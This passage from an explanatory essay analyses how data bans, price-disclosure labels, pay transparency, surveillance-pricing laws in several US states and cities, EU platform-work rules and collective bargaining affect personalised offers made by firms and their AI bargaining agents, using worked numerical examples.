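The money must not depend on accepting the firm's job. Suppose only people who take the job receive a payment, which they expect to be $8. The worker with a $10 reservation wage will then accept a wage of $2, the one with a $14 reservation wage will accept $6, and so on. The firm's profit before tax rises to $100, the 40 per cent tax raises $40, and each worker gets the expected $8. All five end up with exactly their reservation wages, and the firm keeps $60 after tax, the same as it would with no tax. If everyone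 receives the payment whether they work or not, the firm can't recover it this way. It could still try to report less profit, for example by paying high fees to a related company abroad.

Making it easier for rival platforms to enter would address the lack of competition itself. A city could let drivers take their ratings and trip history to a new app, or stop platforms from punishing people who also work for someone else. New platforms would compete for couriers, whereas the free entry that undid Seattle's floor brought in more couriers to compete for the same deliveries. But a new app that only divides up existing customers may leave drivers waiting longer for work on each app, and small platforms often fail. Juno and Via, two of the companies that supplied data for New York's original pay formula, no longer operate there.

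## What do limits on personal data, disclosure duties and collective bargaining achieve?

Pay floors and caps restrict the terms a firm can offer. Other rules change what the two sides know when they bargain, or who does the bargaining. A law can stop a firm from using personal data to estimate a person's reservation value, require it to tell people that it has used their data, or help people compare their offers with other people's. A union can replace thousands of private negotiations with one.

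### Removing an input

A ban on some kinds of personal data makes the firm's estimates less accurate. As the five-worker example showed, if those estimates start out very good, making them a little worse mostly moves money to the workers. Each further loss of accuracy helps the workers less and causes more worthwhile deals to fail. A ban achieves nothing if the agent can work out the same information from other data, as it could with the couriers who chose daily pay.

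Salary history bans are the nearest thing to a real test of limits on personal data. Many American states and cities forbid employers to ask applicants what they earned in earlier jobs. Past pay is a good clue to an applicant's reservation wage, because few people leave a job for one that pays less. Bessen, Meng and Denk (2020), in *Perpetuating Inequality*, compared places that introduced bans with places that did not. After a ban, the pay of people who changed jobs rose by about 5 per cent, and by more for women (8 per cent) and African-Americans (13 per cent). Employers also advertised wages more often, perhaps because this was the obvious alternative to estimating what each applicant would accept. States that pass these bans tend to pass other labour laws too, so the bans may not have caused all of the rise.

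Barach and Horton (2021), in *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?*, avoid that problem with an experiment that hid applicants' past pay from a random group of employers on an online job market. These employers looked at more applicants and examined them more closely. The people they hired had earned 13 per cent less in the past, on average, than other employers' hires. Workers who bargained over their wage did better when the employer couldn't see their past pay.

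The theory of personalised offers predicts the bargaining result. The change in who got hired suggests that employers also use past pay to judge ability. Without it, they had to assess ability themselves, which gave some cheaper workers a chance they would otherwise have missed and presumably took one from some workers with high past earnings. Banning data that indicates what someone would accept also removes whatever that data reveals about their work.

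People can also undo a ban by volunteering the information. Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2020), in *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?*, surveyed Americans and found that 25 per cent would disclose their pay whether or not they were asked, 58 per cent would do so only if asked, and 17 per cent never would.

Suppose the five workers with reservation wages of $10, $14, $18, $22 and $26 currently earn those amounts, and the firm, which can't ask what they earn, offers everyone $18. The $22 and $26 workers show their payslips and get hired at those wages. This doesn't hurt the others, because $18 is still the firm's best offer to people who stay silent. But if the $18 worker also shows a payslip, the firm knows that the remaining two would work for $14 or less, and its best offer to them falls to $14. The $18 worker gains at most a cent, while the other two lose $4 each.

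Recruiters do seem to draw conclusions about candidates who don't disclose their salary. In a later experiment by the same three economists, hundreds of recruiters assessed more than 2,000 job applications, some of which mentioned the candidate's salary. The recruiters offered more to candidates who disclosed higher pay, and judged those who disclosed nothing to be of lower quality and in a weaker bargaining position.

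A salary history ban would do little to constrain an AI agent that bargains for an employer. California's ban, for instance, lets employers ask what pay an applicant expects and use a past salary that the applicant mentions unprompted. An agent that can chat for as long as the applicant likes gives the applicant many opportunities to mention one.

### Warning people

A disclosure duty requires the firm to tell people that it has an estimate, but doesn't make the estimate less accurate. Since 10 November 2025, a business that shows a New Yorker a personalised price has had to add the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act*, a law firm's summary of the rules, puts the penalty at up to $1,000 per violation. American shops challenged the duty as a breach of their free speech, but they lost.

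In theory, a warning can help people a lot. In the two-offer game where half the workers would do the job for $10, those workers gained nothing if they were short-sighted and $10.80 each if they were far-sighted. A label could help short-sighted workers get that gain if it made them realise that their answer today will affect tomorrow's offer. But when 80 per cent of workers would accept $10, even the far-sighted ones gained nothing, because the firm repeated its low offer. By the same reasoning, a warning helps buyers who are able to refuse and whose refusal the seller will believe.

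People also have to notice the label and understand it. The OECD tested this with participants in Ireland and Chile in *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (2021). The disclosures did little to help people recognise personalised pricing and had no clear effect on what they bought. New York's label may work better, because the experiment was online with hypothetical purchases and New York's wording is blunter.

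New York's label also doesn't show whether a buyer's data raised or lowered the price. Someone who sees it on a $90 pair of headphones can't tell whether a stranger would pay $80 or $120. If the label appears on many products, people will probably stop reading it. Connecticut's wording, which applies to some online sellers from July 2027, is more useful: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". But it still leaves out the size of the increase. A label that showed the price without personal data next to the personalised one would let buyers see what their data had cost them and give them a figure to haggle with.

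The disclosure label may affect sellers more than buyers. A shop that would be embarrassed to print it can avoid it by charging everyone the same price, much as Instacart dropped its price tests once they became public. The remaining users of personalised prices will then be firms that expect little harm from the label, probably including some whose customers cannot buy elsewhere.

### Comparing offers

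Pay transparency lets workers see what colleagues earn for the same job. A worker who learns that a colleague gets $18 knows that the firm can afford that much, and can ask for it.

In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) studied American state laws that protect workers' right to ask colleagues what they earn. Wages fell by about 2 per cent after these laws took effect. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson suggest that when workers can compare pay, firms bargain harder because firms expect a generous deal for one worker to bring demands from the rest. Wages fell least in jobs where individuals already had little bargaining power, such as those covered by a union contract.

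The five workers show why the starting point matters. Two sections ago, workers with good agents of their own split each surplus equally with the firm and earned $20, $22, $24, $26 and $28, a total gain of $30. Now suppose they can all see each other's pay, and each insists on the highest wage the firm pays anyone. If the firm paid one worker $28, it would have to pay all five $28 and would be left with $10. It would earn more, $36, by paying no one more than $18 and hiring three people. The workers' total gain would then fall from $30 to $12.

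If the firm had been making perfect personalised offers instead, the same open pay would have raised the workers' gain from zero to $12. The American laws that Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson studied applied mostly to people who could bargain at least a little, unlike a courier who has six seconds to accept or refuse a trip. Their finding is therefore a warning about transparency for workers with some individual power, but only weak evidence against it for workers who face an agent that never improves its offers.

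The effect of pay transparency also depends on whose pay people can see. Cullen (2024) reviews the research in *Is Pay Transparency Good?* and concludes that showing people what other firms pay has tended to raise wages, because workers move or negotiate and employers compete harder. Comparing pay across apps, for example, gives couriers a reason to switch, while comparing pay between couriers on the same app makes the company reluctant to give any of them a raise.

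Either comparison is difficult when offers are personalised, because workers can learn little about what they would get from a colleague's offer, whereas a posted wage is the same for everyone. An app could publish its average pay per mile without revealing that it pays its least demanding couriers 20 per cent below that average. A useful rule would require the app to publish the whole spread of offers for similar trips, including the offers that couriers refused.

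### Personal prices in American law

Most American laws on personalised offers protect buyers, and most are very new. New York's legislature passed the strictest state bill, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June 2026, as the privacy group EPIC reported in *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). The bill would replace the label with a ban on "surveillance pricing", in which an algorithm sets prices at least partly from personal data so that customers pay different amounts for the same thing. It would also ban businesses from collecting personal data for that purpose. The state's attorney general could seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

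The bill is not yet law. Despite its headline, International Business Times UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to act on it. On 1 December the state's Business Council was still asking for a veto, according to Bolt's *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (2026). Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that legislators amend it in January. In *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project calls for such an amendment to restore individuals' right to sue, which legislators had removed. Business groups would presumably seek amendments that weaken the bill.

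Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's guide, compares the laws that three other states have already passed. Maryland's has applied since 1 October 2026, but only to large food shops and grocery delivery services. They may not use personal data to charge a particular customer more for food exempt from sales tax. An earlier version would also have protected groups of customers, so a shop may have more freedom to raise prices for a whole group than for one person.

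New Jersey's law takes effect in August 2027. It covers groceries, defined broadly to include toiletries and pet food, and applies to groups as well as individuals. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in July 2027, bans surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services in general and requires other online sellers to use the label about increased prices.

California's surveillance pricing bill, AB 2564, passed both houses but did not reach the governor. The Senate passed it by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly then had to approve the Senate's changes by midnight, when the session ended, but ran out of time, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

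Cities have started to act too. Seattle's ban on surveillance pricing became law in October 2026, and New York City's council passed one by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The council cited a whistleblower who claimed that a ride-hailing company's app charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low, since they might have no other way to get home. One insider's account doesn't establish that this happened, but if it did, the company was using the kind of urgent need that makes a personalised offer exploitative.

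The Federal Trade Commission has moved more cautiously. In a policy statement proposed in August 2026, it accepted that it has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but argued that businesses may break existing law if they fail to tell customers how personal data affects a price. This approach is closer to New York's label than to the state's proposed ban. In October the commission also ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers could settle some factual questions that drivers' trip records leave open.

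With only a few dollars at stake in most deals, these penalties differ widely in how strongly they deter firms. Suppose a personalised price earns a shop an extra $4. New York City's bill allows fines of up to $1,000 per transaction, according to *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026). At the maximum fine, the shop would lose money on average if the city caught more than one such sale in 250. In New Jersey, customers may be able to claim three times their loss. If that were the only remedy, the shop would lose money only if it faced claims for more than a third of these sales. Maryland must give a business 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, so a shop that stops when caught pays no penalty.

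### The trouble with discounts

Nearly all of these laws make exceptions for discounts. This is reasonable, because a ban on student fares or loyalty points would be unpopular and would hurt people with little money. But a firm can also set a high price and offer each person a different discount, which can have the same effect as setting personal prices.

The product that costs $10 to make has five possible buyers, who would pay $30, $26, $22, $18 and $14. The most profitable single price is $22. If the law forbids personal increases but allows personal discounts, the seller can raise the list price to $30 and send vouchers for $4, $8, $12 and $16 to the four buyers who would pay less. Nobody pays more than the list price, and the seller takes the whole $60 of surplus. Connecticut's label about increased prices would not appear on any of the five sales.

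The seller couldn't do this if every discount had to be open to anyone who met a published condition. Suppose the two buyers willing to pay the least are students. The seller keeps its price at $22 for everyone else and offers students either $14 or $18, which are equally profitable. Its profit rises from $36 to $44, at least one more person buys, and nobody pays more than before. Public discounts can therefore preserve much of the benefit of charging people different prices.

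New Jersey takes this approach, and so did an earlier version of California's bill, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026). New York's One Fair Price Act goes further. It would allow loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as teachers, veterans and older people if they have public terms and are open to everyone who qualifies, but it would not allow discounts based on surveillance of an individual. Maryland and Connecticut are less strict. Both exempt certain offers meant to keep a customer, and Connecticut also exempts certain offers meant to win a new one. A customer who is about to leave often has a low reservation value, so a retention offer can amount to a personalised offer.

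A seller can also write a published condition that serves the same purpose as a personal estimate of what a buyer will pay. "Ten per cent off for anyone who leaves an item in their basket overnight" is public and treats everyone alike, but it picks out people who hesitate at the full price. It works less well than a personal estimate because keen buyers can learn the rule and wait until morning, so it may do little harm.

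The exceptions are also politically contested. Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, reports that the Business Council argues New York's bill would stop companies from giving certain discounts to particular customers. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this. The Council's complaint has some merit. In the five-buyer example, only personal discounts bring in both the $18 and the $14 buyer at the seller's most profitable prices. But the freedom to personalise prices also lets the seller collect $12 from the three buyers who would have bought anyway.

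### An agent that knows only the conversation

Legislators wrote these laws with data brokers and browsing histories in mind, but an AI agent may be able to personalise prices using only what customers tell it while bargaining. For example, an online shop's agent might know nothing about its customers beforehand and quote them all $200 for a pair of headphones. A customer who mentions a flight the next morning might end up paying $190, while one who says they are a student comparing three shops might pay $120.

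Whether a law applies to this agent depends mainly on how the law defines personal data. New York's bill covers any data that could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a specific consumer or device. A customer's chat messages seem to fit, since the shop can connect them to an account or a phone. Connecticut's definition requires that the data was collected using technology, and a chat window meets that requirement. These are interpretations of the wording, and courts may disagree.

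| Rule | Does it reach the headphone agent? | What could the agent still do? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's label | Probably | Anything, with a label on the price |
| New York's One Fair Price Act, unsigned | Probably | Give discounts with public conditions |
| Connecticut, from July 2027 | Probably | Perhaps haggle down from a high list price |
| Maryland | No, since it restricts food prices | For food, perhaps haggle down from a high list price |
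| New Jersey, from August 2027 | No, since it covers groceries | For groceries, give discounts with public conditions |
| FTC's proposal | If the shop hides how it uses the chat | Anything it has explained to customers |

Where the law allows personal discounts, a firm whose agent starts with a high price and then lowers it can defend each reduction as a discount. For example, it can say that a customer with a flight to catch got a smaller discount than others but did not pay more than the list price.

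New York's bill has the opposite problem, because a counteroffer of $120 is also data linked to a specific consumer. Read literally, the bill might stop an AI agent from accepting that offer unless everyone else could have the same price. That would come close to banning haggling by software, while a human shop assistant could still haggle. Some people would gain from this and others, like the student, would lose. A narrower rule would let the agent respond to the price a customer offers but not to reasons for urgency. It would be hard to enforce, since a language model processes both in the same message.

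These laws protect consumers and do little for small suppliers, so a firm that sells to Walmart through a bargaining bot must rely on ordinary contract law.

### Rules for pay

Colorado's bill HB26-1210 would have banned both individualised prices and individualised wages based on surveillance data. Baker Botts' *Colorado Pioneers First-in-Nation Ban On "Surveillance Pricing" And Algorithmic Wage Setting* (2026) called it a national first in May, but the governor vetoed it in June.

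The bill still matters as a model. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*, an exception would have let employers set individual wages using data about the tasks a worker had to perform. Employers would have had to tell workers before hiring them what data the algorithm considered and how. Workers could also have asked what data the employer collected, and corrected or challenged it. The exception would not have covered an agent that set a courier's pay using a chat that revealed the courier's rent was due, because rent has nothing to do with the tasks.

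The exception could still let platforms use data that shows how little workers will accept. Most of the proposed state laws on algorithmic pay have a similar exception for data about the services that workers perform, according to the National Law Review. A platform might argue that this covers a courier's record of completed trips. But that record also shows which low offers the courier accepted, and so roughly what they would accept next time. A careful law would let platforms use data on how well somebody did a job, but not on how little pay they accepted for it.

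New York has its own bill to prohibit "surveillance wages", which a senator introduced in February 2026 and the Senate sent to its labour committee. California has passed a related law, SB 947, mainly about discipline and dismissal. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says it stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, or to analyse their behaviour. An estimate of what someone will accept is arguably an analysis of their behaviour, but the word "solely" suggests that an employer might comply by having a manager glance at the estimate before approving an offer.

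The EU has gone further for platform workers. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to make it easier for these workers to establish that they are employees, which can entitle them to a minimum wage and other rights. Platforms must also explain their automated systems, including those that set the price of individual jobs. Workers can have a human review important decisions and can contest them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

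The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, and from collecting data about them when they are not working or offering to work. These bans would cover an agent that judged from a courier's tone how desperate they were, but would be less likely to cover one that acted on a message the courier sent to the platform during a shift, such as "my rent is due on Friday". The platform would have to disclose that it used such messages to set pay, but it could keep using them unless other law, such as data protection law, prevented it.

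For most Europeans, these rights are not yet in national law. All but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth seems to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside them. About half of the others were debating bills. The delay affects many of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps.

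Subcontracting can also make it unclear who is responsible for a low offer. If an app assigns deliveries and a subcontractor sets the pay, each can blame the other. In Germany, many food couriers work for subcontractors rather than for the app. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has asked the government for a draft law and suggested making platforms employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support direct employment in *Employees without Employers*.

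The UN's International Labour Organization also adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026. Its conventions bind only the countries that ratify them and normally come into force a year after the second ratification, so this one can't have changed anybody's pay yet.

### Asking for the file

People in Britain and the EU have a right to see their own data. Drivers used this right to get the trip records for the Oxford audit of Uber. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber and its rival Ola to tell drivers more about the companies' automated decisions, including ones that affected pay.

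A trip record doesn't show what the same trip would have paid someone else, so a single driver learns little from it about personalised offers. Pooling hundreds of drivers' records helps, but it takes so long that the platform may change its algorithm before the work is finished.

AI agents could make access requests more revealing. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* wrote a private note with each offer, recording their beliefs about the other side. If a platform's agent notes that a courier "will probably take £9", the note is information about an identifiable person, so the courier has a strong claim to see it. If the platform disclosed the note, nobody would have to infer the estimate from millions of trips.

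The firm can try to avoid disclosing the note by arguing that it would reveal a trade secret, or it can delete the note once the deal is done. It can also use an agent that never writes its estimate down, so the estimate exists only as numbers inside the model while it produces an offer. A legal duty to keep the notes and every offer, including refused ones, would make the right to see them much more valuable. It would also create a larger store of sensitive data about what each worker would accept, so the law would need to stop the firm from using that data to make its next offer.

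### One bargain for everyone

Limits on personal data and disclosure duties still leave each worker to bargain with the agent alone. If a union contract fixes a single rate, there is no reason for the agent to estimate the lowest wage each worker would accept, at least for setting pay.

Collective bargaining also raises the amount a firm can lose from a refusal. When the $10 worker turns down a personalised offer, the firm loses at most $20. When all five workers refuse together, it loses everything it would have earned from them, up to $60. An agent that never improves an offer can therefore lose the firm more money when it faces a union than when it faces one courier.

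Suppose the union and the firm are equally strong, have to agree on one wage for everybody, and get nothing if they fail. Nash's solution picks the wage that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

| Wage for all | Hires | Workers' gain | Firm's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | 3 | $12 | $36 | 432 |
| $22 | 4 | $24 | $32 | 768 |
| $23 | 4 | $28 | $28 | 784 |
| $26 | 5 | $40 | $20 | 800 |
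| $27 | 5 | $45 | $15 | 675 |

They settle on $26, and the firm hires all five. The workers gain $40, compared with $30 if each had an equally strong agent and bargained separately. They gain more because everyone is paid the same wage, which has to be high enough for the worker who is hardest to attract. If some workers were less productive or the firm had high fixed costs, $26 might be too high, and members would lose their jobs if the union misjudged this.

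A contract also prevents newcomers from undercutting other workers. New couriers who had never joined the informal agreement to refuse low offers could accept less, but a contract binds the firm to pay them the same rate. The rate can be public without making the firm bargain harder with individuals, which fits Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's finding that transparency barely lowers pay where unions negotiate it.

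Setting a rate for each trip isn't enough, because the platform can still send the worst trips to the couriers least likely to refuse them. To prevent this, a union needs a rule on how the platform assigns work, such as offering each job to the nearest free courier, and the records to check whether the platform follows the rule. Paying by the hour removes most of the problem, though it doesn't settle who gets the shifts. Just Eat couriers in Denmark have been paid by the hour under a union agreement since 2021.

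In many places platform workers first need the legal right to bargain collectively. Self-employed people who agree on a common price can break competition law, just as shops that fix prices can. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise in 2024, and California's legislature did so in 2025. The European Commission announced in 2022 that it would not use EU competition rules against self-employed people in a weak position who bargain together.

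A union also has a reservation value, which is the lowest rate its members would vote for. This depends largely on how long they could go without pay, and an agent that has chatted with every courier for a year may be able to estimate that better than the union can. If the agent works out that most couriers could not miss more than a week's earnings, the firm can wait out a one-week strike and expect a cheaper deal. The EU directive bans a similar practice by forbidding platforms to use personal data to predict whether workers will organise or take collective action. The American laws on personalised prices have no equivalent, so a union there would have to write such a ban into its contract.
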